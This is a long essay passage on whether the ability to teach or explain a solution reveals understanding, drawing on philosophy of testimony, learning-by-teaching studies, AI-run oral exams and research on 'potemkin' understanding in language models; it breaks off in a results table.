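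*Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2019) holds that a speaker can produce an understanding of a phenomenon in others without having it, provided that the speaker understands the theory used to make sense of it. On this view, Stella understands the theory of evolution but not evolution itself, since she doesn't think the theory describes anything real. That may be right, but it does little to help a critic of the premise, because Stella herself can explain how the parts of the theory fit together and what it implies for a new case, which is the kind of grasp a teaching test is meant to detect. A mathematician who rejects proof by contradiction could teach such a proof in the same way, and might even be unusually clear about which step the proof depends on.

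Krista, a real high-school student described by the Cultural Cognition Project, is rather like Stella. The researcher Ronald Hermann selected her for interview because of her near-perfect score on evolution. She rejects the theory as contrary to her faith, but tutors other students in a course that covers the natural history of life. The Project also reports that correct answers to a standard American survey question about evolution rise from 55 to 81 per cent when the question begins "According to the theory of evolution". Many people evidently know what the theory implies but decline to endorse it, so a teacher's disbelief is not a sign that they fail to understand it.

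Joseph Jacotot made the most radical claim, that one can teach what one does not know. Jacotot, a French exile who taught at the University of Louvain, drew this conclusion from an experience in 1818 that Rancière (1987) recounts in *Le maître ignorant* (*The Ignorant Schoolmaster*). Jacotot's students knew no French, and he knew no Dutch. Through an interpreter, he gave them a bilingual edition of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* and told them to learn the French text using the translation. Once they were halfway through the first book, he had them keep repeating what they had learned and read the rest only well enough to recount it. He then asked them to write in French about what they had read. He expected dreadful mistakes, but by his account they managed as well as many French people would have.

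The original episode does not support this, because Jacotot knew French. Rancière concedes the ambiguity. Süri, in *Le Maître ignorant en savait trop. À propos de Rancière et Jacotot*, argues that the master was absent rather than ignorant, and that the students knew more than the story suggests. Jacotot himself wrote that only some of the first arrivals did not understand him. Educated people in the region commonly used French as a second language, and the stronger students very probably helped the weaker ones.

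Jacotot went on to teach subjects he chose because he was ignorant of them. The best examples are painting and the piano, since he was by all accounts incompetent at both. If his pupils learned to play, they did not learn from his knowledge of playing. He also taught law students to plead in Dutch, which he still did not speak. This is a weaker example because, according to Rancière, he had taught law at Dijon, and the students presumably already knew Dutch.

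In Rancière's analysis, the understanding of *Télémaque* came from Fénelon, the translator and the students. Jacotot had no language in which to explain French to the students, so he could not use his own understanding of it. He contributed an order and the will to see it carried out. In Jacotot's manual, as Süri describes it, the teacher treats every mistake as a lapse of attention, tells pupils that they have spoken without looking, and makes them look again. A teacher can say this about any subject. A learner might correct a midpoint proof after such a remark, even though the remark contained nothing about midpoints.

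The remaining case is the lecturer who recites a script. Gaszczyk imagines a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding a word of it, and accepts that the class may still come to understand the subject. Their understanding comes from the textbook's author and from what they work out for themselves. Gaszczyk replies that this teacher is arguably not explaining anything, because the teacher doesn't intend to explain. That reply doesn't cover a lecturer who has memorised the five-point proof, sincerely wants the class to understand it, and wrongly believes that reciting it fluently amounts to understanding it. Strevens's biology student, who has memorised the correct account of effective population, could give a lecture like this. An alert listener might see something the lecturer has never noticed, that the proof sorts points by whether their coordinates are even or odd because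 the midpoint formula divides by two.

I think it is hard to deny that this lecturer has taught the listener why the proof works. A defender of the premise could try to deny it by distinguishing teaching from merely causing someone to learn. Habgood-Coote draws this distinction using the example of a swimming teacher who pushes the students into the pool. The students may learn to swim, but they have not relied on the teacher's judgement, and the teacher deserves no credit for their learning. Perhaps the lecturer is in the same position, and Jacotot at the piano certainly seems to be.

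This defence creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If teaching means guiding a learner by one's own grasp of the solution, the first premise is true by definition, but the second premise, that the model teaches the solution, already assumes that the model has that grasp. A gain in the learner's score cannot show that it does, because the lecturer's audience gains too. If teaching instead means bringing a learner to understand by what one says, a gain could establish the second premise, but the lecturer is a counterexample to the first. There may be a third sense of "teaching" on which both premises hold and an examiner could check the second, but none of these authors has supplied one. The same difficulty arises, less obviously, for tests that give a model teacher the worked solution in advance.

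### Whether telling can pass understanding on

The premise that teaching requires understanding would be more plausible if understanding passed from teacher to learner like a book, since nobody can hand over a book they don't have. Philosophers have often thought of knowledge this way, holding that a listener can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Lackey used cases like Stella's to argue against that principle. But many philosophers have doubted that understanding can be handed over at all.

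Gaszczyk attributes the doubt to Linda Zagzebski and Alison Hills, among others. On their view, a speaker can give a listener truths, but the listener must grasp alone how they fit together. Testimony can at most prepare the listener to do so. Rancière presents a related argument through Jacotot. A textbook already consists of reasoning meant to make its subject clear. If a pupil doesn't follow it, the teacher explains it with more reasoning, which the pupil may not follow either. Either each explanation needs another, or at some point the pupil simply sees it. The argument suggests that pupils must take this last step themselves. Explanations can still help, contrary to what Jacotot supposed, because some reasoning is easier to follow than other reasoning.

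Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, defends the opposite view, that understanding can be transmitted. Greco takes understanding to be systematic knowledge of what depends on what, which is close to Grimm's account. If speakers can transmit knowledge by testimony, and a series of history lectures is a kind of extended testimony, there seems to be no reason they could not transmit this knowledge too. Greco thinks that universities exist partly to do so. He suggests that people feel understanding can't be transmitted because good education also aims to teach students to produce knowledge for themselves. Chemistry students, for example, run experiments mainly to learn how to run them, rather than to find out the results, which they could look up.

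An example that Gaszczyk takes from Grimm seems to favour Greco. A colleague asks why you are late for work, you answer "Traffic", and the colleague understands at once, but only because they already know how roads, cars and working hours are connected and just needed to hear which familiar cause was at work. Pritchard's child also heard one true sentence about a cause, but still had no idea how wiring could start a fire. The single word "parity" might be enough for a number theorist stuck on the midpoint problem, while a ten-year-old would need the coloured grid and half an hour. How much a speaker must convey, and so how much a successful lesson reveals about the speaker, depends heavily on what the listener already knows.

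The dispute therefore matters less to the premise than one might expect. If learners must always see the point for themselves, a teacher can prompt them to see something that the teacher does not. If Greco is right, someone must have produced the understanding before others could distribute it, but that person need not be the one who gives the lesson. Greco himself distinguishes producing from distributing, and says that the standard is stricter for what enters a community's stock of knowledge than for what circulates within it. If a class comes to understand evolution from a textbook, that is very good evidence that somebody understood evolution, but weaker evidence that the person who read the textbook to them did.

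### Understanding without being able to explain

The converse of the premise is that whatever understands a solution can teach it. The strong argument does not need this converse, but anyone who concludes that a model doesn't understand a solution because it teaches it badly is assuming something like it.

Everyday speech suggests that people can understand something without being able to explain it. "I understand it, but I can't explain it" is an ordinary remark, whereas "I don't understand it, but I can explain it" sounds absurd, as Turri says. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote more generally in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi's examples do not fully establish that understanding is possible without the ability to explain, because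 recognising a face is different from understanding why something is so. Similarly, a cyclist who stays upright without being able to say how may not understand balance at all.

Peter Lipton's *Understanding without Explanation* (2009) argues that people can gain the benefits of an explanation, such as knowledge of causes, without having one. For example, someone who watches a moving model of the solar system may see why Mars seems to reverse its course as the Earth overtakes it, but be unable to put this into words. A child who has played with the coloured grid might be in the same position. Asked about points one third of the way along, the child might draw a new pattern with nine colours and say that ten points are enough, but give no reason except "because of the colours". Such a child can say what would change if the problem changed, which is good evidence of understanding on Grimm's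 account. On Hills's account, which requires the ability to explain, the child would understand only in part.

Expertise can even get in the way of explaining. Habgood-Coote cites an experiment by Flegal and Anderson (2008) in which skilled golfers played worse after describing what they did, while novices did not. This shows that describing a skill can harm it, but not that skilled people describe it badly. Habgood-Coote also cites studies suggesting that the more automatic a performance has become, the less able people are to describe or remember it. An articulate expert can still misjudge an audience. Someone can understand evolution thoroughly and have none of the abilities needed to explain it to novices. Gaszczyk borrows a list of these abilities from Michel Croce, which includes sensitivity to what the novice needs and already knows, and skill at drawing ideas out of people.

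A lesson can fail for many reasons besides a lack of understanding, and the more often people who understand a solution fail to teach it, the less a failure counts against understanding. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who understand a solution would teach it successfully, and 20 per cent of those who do not. A success is then three times as probable from someone who understands (60 to 20), while a failure is only twice as probable from someone who does not (80 to 40). If the success rates were 30 and 10 per cent instead, a success would still be three times as probable from someone who understands, but a failure would be less than 1.3 times as probable from someone who does not (90 to 70).

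### Fixed lectures and responsive lessons

The lecturer who is a counterexample to the premise gives a fixed lecture, whatever the class says. Teaching often involves more, because learners make mistakes the teacher did not foresee, and the teacher has to work out what went wrong and find an example that addresses it.

A learner might hear that the midpoint proof sorts points by even and odd, and remember that chessboards work like that. The learner then colours a point white if its two coordinates add up to an even number and black if they add up to an odd one. Among any three points, two must share a colour, so the learner concludes that three points are enough to guarantee a midpoint with integer coordinates. The rule is wrong, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both white and their midpoint is (½, ½). But two points in the same class of the real proof always share a colour, so the learner has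 found a condition that is necessary but not sufficient.

A teacher with a stock answer for the quadrant confusion would do badly here, because both pairs in that answer fit the learner's new rule. On the chessboard, (1, 1) and (2, 3) have no whole midpoint and differ in colour, while (3, 5) and (−1, −3) have a whole midpoint and match in colour. Seeing these pairs would probably make the learner more confident in the rule. To help, a teacher has to identify the new rule, find a pair that breaks it, and ideally explain that it fails because the midpoint formula halves each coordinate separately, whereas the colour depends only on whether the sum of the coordinates is even.

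Neither the lecturer with the memorised proof nor the textbook reader can do any of this. Stella and Janine could do the equivalent in their own subjects. Stella would be able to answer a student who asks why there are still apes, and Janine would be able to deal with a somersault that goes wrong in a new way. But both already had the relevant understanding. So if teaching must include responding to students, most of the people who still count as able to teach were never counterexamples to the premise about understanding.

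Jacotot is a partial exception. He could tell the learner with the chessboard to try the rule on some examples, which requires no knowledge of the problem. If the learner picks pairs of the same colour at random, about half of them will have no whole midpoint, so three pairs would expose the mistake about seven times in eight. But the learner would then have to find the four classes alone, and Jacotot would have given the same advice for the quadrant confusion or for a mistake in long division. An examiner can see this by reading the lesson, but not from the learner's score alone.

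A tutor could conceivably be built like Ned Block's conversation machine, with a stored reply for every mistake a learner might make. It would teach responsively, but all the understanding would belong to whoever wrote the replies, so responsive teaching by a tutor that understands nothing is conceivable. A real tutor would need far fewer replies. Learners tend to make the same few mistakes, and a list of a dozen, with a good reply to each, would be enough for many lessons. Many experienced human teachers work partly from such a list, and some of them are probably Aristotle's people of mere experience, who have found that a certain remark helps and never asked why.

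Responsive teaching becomes strong evidence of understanding when the student makes a mistake that nobody thought to put on such a list. Using the invented numbers again, suppose that an examiner builds the lesson around an unfamiliar mistake, and that success falls from 60 to 40 per cent among those who understand and from 20 to 4 per cent among those who do not. A success now favours understanding by ten to one, instead of three to one. A failure counts against it by only 96 to 60, or 1.6 to one, so passing the harder lesson is stronger evidence for understanding than failing it is against.

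A lesson of this kind is much like Turing's oral examination. Each unforeseen mistake gives the teacher a slightly different problem, and the reply shows whether the teacher can say what follows from the change. An examiner could also ask the teacher directly, with no learner present, what is wrong with the chessboard rule. A teacher who answers with (0, 0) and (1, 1), and explains why the sum of the coordinates is not enough, gives the same evidence of understanding the proof whether or not a learner learns anything from the answer.

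## What research on people shows about explaining and teaching as tests

The lecturer who recites a memorised proof shows that people can teach without understanding. The weak form of the argument depends on how common this is, which one example can't establish. Psychologists and education researchers have studied explaining and teaching for decades, but mostly to improve learning rather than to find out what a lesson reveals about the teacher.

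Much of the research on people concerns the claim that teaching improves the teacher's own understanding. People often confuse this with the claim that teaching reveals the teacher's understanding, and some popular study advice relies on both. The "Feynman technique", named after the physicist Richard Feynman, tells students to explain a topic in simple words, notice where the explanation breaks down, and study that part again. Students who follow it use the explanation first to test what they understand and then to learn what they missed.

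### Learning by teaching

Teaching helps the teacher learn, but only modestly on average. Kobayashi (2024) combined 39 studies that compared people who studied material and then taught it with people who only studied it. Those who taught learned more, by 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person who taught ahead of about 61 per cent of those who did not. The benefit was larger, at 0.48 standard deviations, for people who knew while studying that they would have to teach.

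Some of the benefit of teaching comes from preparing to teach. *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found an effect of 0.35 for preparing to teach and 0.56 for preparing and then teaching. One of the five hypotheses in *Why is Learning by Teaching Other Students Effective?* (Kobayashi, 2020) is about motivation. If people study harder because they expect an audience, they would learn more even if they never taught the lesson.

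The finding that tutors learn by teaching doesn't establish that lessons reveal understanding. Suppose that teaching raised every tutor's test score by five points. The tutors who understood least might still give the best lessons. The effect even counts against the premise that only those who understand a solution can teach it, because tutors who learn from giving a lesson must have had something left to learn when they started. *Understanding Tutor Learning*, Roscoe and Chi's review of research on students who tutor other students, suggests that even tutors with good marks may have gaps and misconceptions, and that having to explain can push them to notice and repair these. An examiner who grades the end of such a lesson may credit the tutor with understanding that was missing at the beginning.

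Roscoe and Chi also describe a computer program called Betty, which students taught about river ecology. Betty was then given a quiz. The students who taught Betty developed a more integrated knowledge of the subject than students who used the same software without teaching. The quiz also came close to testing the students, because Betty's answers relied only on what they had taught it, so a wrong answer pointed to a mistake or gap in the lesson. A right answer was weaker evidence of understanding, since a student could have copied the information from a book.

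### Explaining a worked example

Human students also match new problems to solutions they have seen. Chi and Bassok (1988), in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, cite an experiment in which students studied the solution to an algebra mixture problem and then solved only 6 per cent of problems that needed a slight change to its equation. The worked solution set one quantity equal to another plus two quarts, and students had great difficulty when a quantity was instead equal to 16 quarts minus another. Chi and Bassok conclude that the students had learned little more than a form into which they could put numbers.

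In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues studied why some students learn more from an example than others. They followed eight people who had never taken a university physics course through several weeks of physics. The students read chapters of a standard textbook and had to answer questions on each chapter correctly before moving on. They then studied three worked examples on Newton's laws, saying aloud what they thought about each line. Finally, they worked on 12 problems modelled on the examples and seven harder ones from the end of the chapter. Chi and colleagues compared the four students who did best on these problems, averaging 82 per cent, with the four who did worst, averaging 46 per cent.

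The stronger students had produced 15.9 explanations per example, and the weaker students 4.3. Nearly all of the stronger students' explanations justified a step, for example by saying what it was for or when it would apply. About a third of the weaker students' explanations only put the diagram into words.

One example concerned a block hanging from strings that meet in a knot. The textbook's solution treats the knot as the body on which the forces act, but gives no reason for choosing the knot over the block. (The forces from all three strings meet at the knot, and they must add up to zero because the knot is at rest.) Three of the four stronger students said they did not follow this line, but none of the weaker students said this. Across the three examples, the stronger students said they did not understand something an average of 9.3 times per example, compared with 1.1 times for the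 weaker students. An examiner who counted admissions of confusion as signs of poor understanding would have ranked the weaker students above the stronger ones.

Chi and Bassok quote a stronger student who is working out what holds up a block hanging from strings. Trying to relate the forces to each other, the student says "It could, well, actually it'd be the force of weight". A weaker student says, more neatly, that there are three forces, two on the upper strings and one from the string going down to the object, but this adds nothing to the diagram. An examiner who preferred tidy explanations might have rated the weaker student higher.

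All eight students had also stated Newton's three laws in their own words before they saw the examples. Chi and colleagues divided the laws into 12 components, such as the requirement to count every force on the body, and both groups mentioned 5.5 of them on average. The researchers infer that the groups understood the laws equally well at that stage and that the stronger students learned more from the examples. Alternatively, the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Either way, the students' explanations of particular steps predicted who would later solve the problems, while their statements of the laws did not. Someone using explanation to test understanding of the midpoint proof should therefore ask why the proof sorts points by even and odd coordinates, and not just ask for the pigeonhole principle in the student's own words.

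The number of explanations a student gave correlated at 0.76 with later success on the 12 problems modelled on the examples, but with only eight students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Talkativeness probably does not account for the result, since the two groups talked about equally while solving problems. But one of the four stronger students explained very little while studying and did most of the explaining later, during the problems, so explaining little at one moment is not good evidence that someone fails to understand.

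The students were also explaining to themselves and had no grade to gain from it. A student who knew that an examiner was counting justifications could learn to produce more of them. The students were also learning as they explained, so the study can't fully separate explanations that reveal understanding from those that create it.

### What people believe they understand

People's answers are unreliable when they are asked whether they understand something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. In variations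 on this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

A general loss of confidence after a difficult writing task is unlikely to fully explain why the ratings fell, because people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms by more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a thing with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and someone who can do that may feel that they know how the speaker works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

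These results favour explanation tests over self-reports, because people learned something about their own understanding by trying to explain. But the experiment measured people's beliefs about their understanding, not how accurately their explanations reflected it. Someone who understood zips well but wrote badly might also have lowered their rating.

Learners, like teachers, can overestimate how well they understand something. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people seem especially prone to this when someone explains something to them, as in an online video. A learner's own opinion of a lesson is therefore a poor measure of whether it worked.

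### Retelling and building

Roscoe and Chi distinguish two ways of tutoring. In "knowledge-telling", tutors summarise what they already know or have just read, and do little to elaborate on it or check their own understanding. In "knowledge-building", they draw new inferences, connect ideas, and correct mistakes they notice in their own explanations. For example, a tutor who reads out the midpoint proof and paraphrases each line is knowledge-telling, while one who works out why there are four classes is knowledge-building.

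In a 2004 experiment, undergraduates studied a text about the human eye. Some then taught the material to another student in person, while others recorded a video lesson. All the tutors mainly summarised the text, and how much they summarised did not correlate significantly with their scores on a later test. Elaborating on the text and thinking aloud about confusing points did correlate with their scores, both for recalling facts and for comprehension. This is direct evidence that elaborating and thinking aloud are signs of what a teacher understands, while summarising, which may take up most of a lesson, is a very weak one.

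Tutors who taught in person did more knowledge-building than those who recorded a video, and did better on questions that asked them to integrate or apply the material. This seems to have been partly because of the learners' questions. *Tutor learning* (2008) reports that tutors were more likely to elaborate and to check their own understanding when a learner's question contained or required an inference. For example, a tutor has much more opportunity to show understanding when a learner asks whether three points would be enough, because a chessboard has two colours, than when a learner asks for the definition of an even number.

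Telling is by far the more common of the two. In one study in the review, 10- to 12-year-olds tutored classmates in mathematics. Demonstrating steps and directing the learner made up 69 per cent of what the tutors did, while argument, explanation and synthesis made up 8 per cent. Graduate students tutoring undergraduates in research methods and secondary-school pupils tutoring younger children in algebra tended to take their examples straight from textbooks or exams.

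Tutors who mostly summarise may still understand the material. In another study, researchers trained 12- and 13-year-olds to explain causes and connections, using prompt cards. The children gave more explanations that integrated and applied what they knew, but many went back to summarising when the researchers took the cards away. They are unlikely to have lost their understanding at that point. Summarising is partly a habit, so a lesson that only retells the textbook is weak evidence either way. Better explanations may also reflect better instructions, so comparisons between tutors are fair only if all of them received the same instructions.

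### What the learner's score depends on

A teaching test measures the learner's results, which depend on the tutor's skill with learners as well as the tutor's knowledge of the subject. Roscoe and Chi's review contains evidence of both effects, although few of the studies it covers set out to compare them.

A tutor's knowledge of the subject affects what they can say. Researchers trained second- to fourth-grade pupils as mathematics tutors and compared those with high and average scores on a standardised mathematics test. Both groups mostly restated the problem, gave the answer or described a procedure. But the high scorers also gave some explanations that connected the procedure to the idea behind it, for example by using an everyday example or checking whether an answer made sense. This fits Aristotle's remark that the ability to teach is a sign of knowledge, although the high scorers did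 not give such explanations most of the time.

A tutor's skill in helping learners affects how well they do, separately from the tutor's knowledge of the subject. In a study of third- to fifth-grade tutors, some were trained to give corrective feedback and others had no training. Learners with a trained tutor solved more problems correctly during the session, although the training did not cover mathematics. In another programme, university athletes who were weak readers taught first-grade children to read. About half of the children made good progress, and their tutors had given more scaffolding, or support that lets learners do part of the work themselves. All of these tutors could presumably read far better than a six-year-old, so a lack of knowledge probably does not explain why the other half made less progress.

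Explaining material to learners can also raise their scores. In a 2001 study, nursing and biology students taught schoolchildren how blood circulates. The tutors knew the subject but had little teaching experience, and more than half of what they did was straightforward explaining. The children still improved significantly and became better at drawing an accurate model of the circulation. In an analysis of which parts of the lessons predicted learning, the tutors' explanations contributed mainly to shallow learning. Deeper learning was associated with scaffolding, such as giving hints and asking questions, which made up only 15 per cent of what the tutors said.

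How the learner is tested therefore affects what a teaching test measures in the teacher. If the learner only has to recall the midpoint proof, a tutor who can only retell it clearly may do as well as one who understands it. A transfer question such as the one-third version is more likely to distinguish the two tutors, because the learner needs a reason that the tutor may have left out or never known.

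### Oral examinations

An oral examination questions the candidate directly, as in Turing's viva voce, so the result does not depend on a learner. Universities are newly interested in these exams because students can now have an AI write their essays. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe a business course at New York University where students handed in thoughtful project reports, but many could not justify a single decision in them when asked in class. Their teachers had the same problem as someone who has a correct solution from a language model and does not know what produced it.

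In one system, an AI voice examines each student about the student's own project and then about a case from the course. Three language models from different companies grade the transcript on five criteria, with zero to four points for each. The system examined 36 students in autumn 2025, for an average of 22 minutes, and 37 in spring 2026, for an average of 30 minutes.

Grading was the first difficulty. When the three models worked separately, they gave identical scores on a criterion only 29 per cent of the time in the autumn and 49 per cent in the spring. Each model then read the other two models' scores and reasons, shown anonymously, and could revise its own. The share of identical scores rose to 74 per cent in the autumn and 86 per cent in the spring. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a usual threshold of 0.80 for good agreement, rose from 0.52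 to 0.86 in the autumn and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the spring.

The lower figures are a better guide than the higher ones to how far independent graders would agree, because graders who confer will agree more afterwards, whether or not they have become more accurate. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models were responding to evidence from the transcripts, but accept that they can't rule out that the models simply moved towards each other's judgments.

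Human examiners can be inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) collects some of the evidence. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. When 28 people graded introductory programming work using the same marking scheme, their agreement was close to zero. However, Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite research that found oral examinations become more reliable when examiners share a marking scheme and settle their criteria in advance.

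Agreement among graders does not show that they are right about who understands. As a partial check, the course instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's grades were close to those of the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter models' lower scores after reading the evidence they had quoted. This agreement, too, came after comparing notes. Somewhat better evidence comes from one topic, the design of experiments, on which the autumn students averaged 1.94 points out of four. The instructors realised that they had given it too little class time, and after they gave it more, the spring students averaged 2.70. The scores seem to have reflected what students had been able to learn, although the students were different and the exam software had also changed.

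In surveys, 70 per cent of the autumn respondents and 66 per cent of the spring respondents agreed that the exam had tested their actual understanding. This is weak evidence, because people judge their own understanding badly. A more informative comment came from a student who said the difficulty was sometimes putting thoughts into English under pressure, rather than knowing the material. An oral exam can therefore underrate people who understand a subject but speak slowly or are working in a second language. Speaking for longer did not help, though. In the autumn, the shortest exam, at nine minutes, received the highest score, and the longest, at 41 minutes, one of the lowest.

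Follow-up questions are useful because a student cannot prepare for all of them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos expect a memorised answer to fail within one or two follow-ups. They also argue that a student who has practised until no follow-up causes trouble has effectively learned the material. Both claims are plausible, but the trials did not test them on people who had only memorised a script. An exam can also be more predictable than its designers intend. The autumn examiner was told to choose one of eight cases at random, but it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, and a student who heard about this could have prepared for that case. In the spring, ordinary code chose the case, and no case came up in more than 22 per cent of the exams.

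Follow-up questions can also give away the answer. If a student has said only that the midpoint proof uses classes of points, "Can you say more about the classes?" gives nothing away. But "Does it matter whether the coordinates are even or odd?" contains the main idea of the proof, and a student who understands nothing can say yes. Challen and Zilles designed their typed exam at the University of Illinois to deal with this. One model questions the student without access to the marking scheme. A second model, hidden from the student, compares the answers with the scheme and guides the first on what to ask next. Students get full credit for a point only if they make it unprompted or after a general prompt, and partial credit if they need a specific question.

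Challen and Zilles first tested the system on simulated students, which were language models instructed to play a part. The topic was an invented scientific procedure, because a model playing an ignorant student may reveal knowledge of a real one. Five cooperative simulated students received the grades their knowledge was supposed to earn. Six others tried tricks, such as demanding the answer and repeating it, or confidently making things up, and all six received the lowest grade. This shows that the design can resist such tricks, but not how often it would, because the researchers revised the system until it produced these results.

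The rule was hard to apply to real students. In a course with 11 students, the system gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. A different model later graded the complete transcripts without seeing those grades and gave the top grade to only two. The original model was also stricter when it graded complete transcripts, so the difference came mainly from the grading method. When it graded turn by turn, it had given too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-up questions. The two researchers graded ten of the transcripts themselves and agreed exactly on six. They disagreed partly about how strictly to require students to volunteer what they know.

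That disagreement is partly about strictness and partly about whether students should get credit for answers the examiner's questions gave away. Challen and Zilles later added a simulated student that knows everything about the topic but volunteers nothing and gives one fact per question. The original system gave this student the top grade, partly because the examiner's questions had begun to include terms from the marking scheme. A model that graded the whole transcript afterwards gave it the second-lowest of the four grades. Challen and Zilles count this as an improvement, because a student who learns the answers from the questions should not get credit for them. But this simulated student did know the material, and a shy person who understands the subject will also lose marks under a rule that guards against leaked answers.

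Asking about a changed version of the problem can reduce this conflict. If an examiner asks what happens to the midpoint proof when the points lie in space, even a very terse student can answer "Nine, because there are eight classes". The question contains neither number, so the examiner can credit the student with both. A less familiar change would be even better.

Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, tried a simpler system that questions students about an essay to judge whether they wrote it. In their demonstration, Drake answered questions about an undergraduate essay he wrote in 2012, and the system reported 95 per cent confidence that he was the author. It was right, but the demonstration tested only the real author, so it can't show how often the system would wrongly accept someone else as the author. The New York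 exams also lack a comparison group, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them. Doing so would require examining some students who are known from independent evidence to understand the material and some who are known not to.

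## When a test made for people tells us about a model

The likelihood ratio determines how much a good explanation should change our minds. It is the probability of explaining that well with understanding, divided by the probability of doing so without it. The odds of understanding after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

The result depends heavily on the second probability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a teacher puts the odds that a student understands the midpoint proof at one to one. The probability that the student explains it well is 0.9 if the student understands it and 0.1 if not. The ratio is 9, so a good explanation raises the odds to nine to one, or a 90 per cent probability of understanding.

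Suppose the same explanation comes from a language model trained on thousands of written explanations. If the model understands the proof, the probability that it explains the proof well is again 0.9. If it does not, it can still draw on what it has read, so we might put that probability at 0.75. The ratio of the two probabilities falls to 1.2, and the probability that the model understands the proof rises only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

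The examiner could then set a changed problem, such as the one-third version. Suppose the model solves it with probability 0.8 if it understands and 0.1 if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 8. Multiplying it by the earlier ratio gives 9.6, which raises the probability that the model understands to about 91 per cent. The table uses these same two probabilities for the student.

| Result (invented numbers) | Student understands | Model understands |
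|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% | 50% |
| Good explanation | 90% | 55% |
| Good explanation, then changed problem solved | 99% | 91% |
| Good explanation, then changed problem failed | 67% | 21% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two results are independent once we know whether the model understands, and they may not be. A text that explains the midpoint proof may also discuss thirds, and a model without understanding could draw on that text for both answers. If such a model solved the changed problem with probability 0.4 after explaining well, the second ratio would be 2 and the final probability would be only about 71 per cent.

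The low figure of 0.1 for a student relies on how we usually judge people. The philosopher Cheryl Chen says in Harvard University's article that, in people, expressing a thought implies understanding it. We assume that someone who says "It's raining" knows about weather and has felt rain. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain that this usually works because a person who can carry out a task also tends to be able to explain it, find errors in it and say what would happen if it changed. These abilities go together because the principles that people cite in an explanation normally also guide what they do. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support each ability, so success at one is weaker evidence of the others.

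### Keystones and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this worry into a formal argument. Developers often test models on exams written for people, such as school and medical exams. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but teachers trust it because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.

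Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, c, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, and M the set that language models can have. A keystone is a set S of strings, as small as possible, such that any f in H that agrees with c on every string in S must be c itself. A person who judges every string in S correctly must therefore understand the concept.

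In the midpoint proof, for example, the concept is two points belonging to the same class. We can suppose that learners misunderstand it in only two ways, by using quadrants or chessboard colours. If we asked whether (1, 2) and (2, 1) belong to the same class, learners with either misunderstanding would say yes. The points share a quadrant, and they share a colour because each pair of coordinates adds up to three. The correct answer is no, since one point is odd-even and the other even-odd. Both misunderstandings lead to the wrong answer, so this single question is a keystone for these learners.

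A model might have an interpretation that no learner has. It could sort points correctly by even and odd when the coordinates are below 1,000, but sort larger points by quadrant. It would then pass the keystone and still get many larger points wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built. Formally, a model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with c on the whole keystone but differs from c somewhere else.

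The main result is that keystones are valid tests for models if M and H are the same set. This condition is stronger than necessary. It is enough for every interpretation in M to be in H too, and an interpretation that no person has does no harm if it fails the keystone. Only a potemkin makes a keystone invalid for models.

A keystone is an ideal test because a person without understanding has zero probability of passing it, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. No real exam meets that standard. A potemkin shows that passing doesn't prove a model understands, but passing may still be evidence of understanding, and the strength of that evidence depends on how common potemkins are.

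There is some independent evidence that M and H differ. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and models gave for solving abstract puzzles on grids. Some rules produced the right answer but were not the intended rule. Models used notably fewer words about objects in these rules than in the ones that matched the intended rule, while people did not, which suggests that models take different kinds of shortcut from people.

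### The 2025 experiment

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models: Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used each concept's definition as its keystone. The researchers marked the models' definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent of them correct.

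Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways. It classified examples, such as by deciding whether two words were a slant rhyme. It generated examples under constraints, such as one about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". It also edited examples, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly.

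| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
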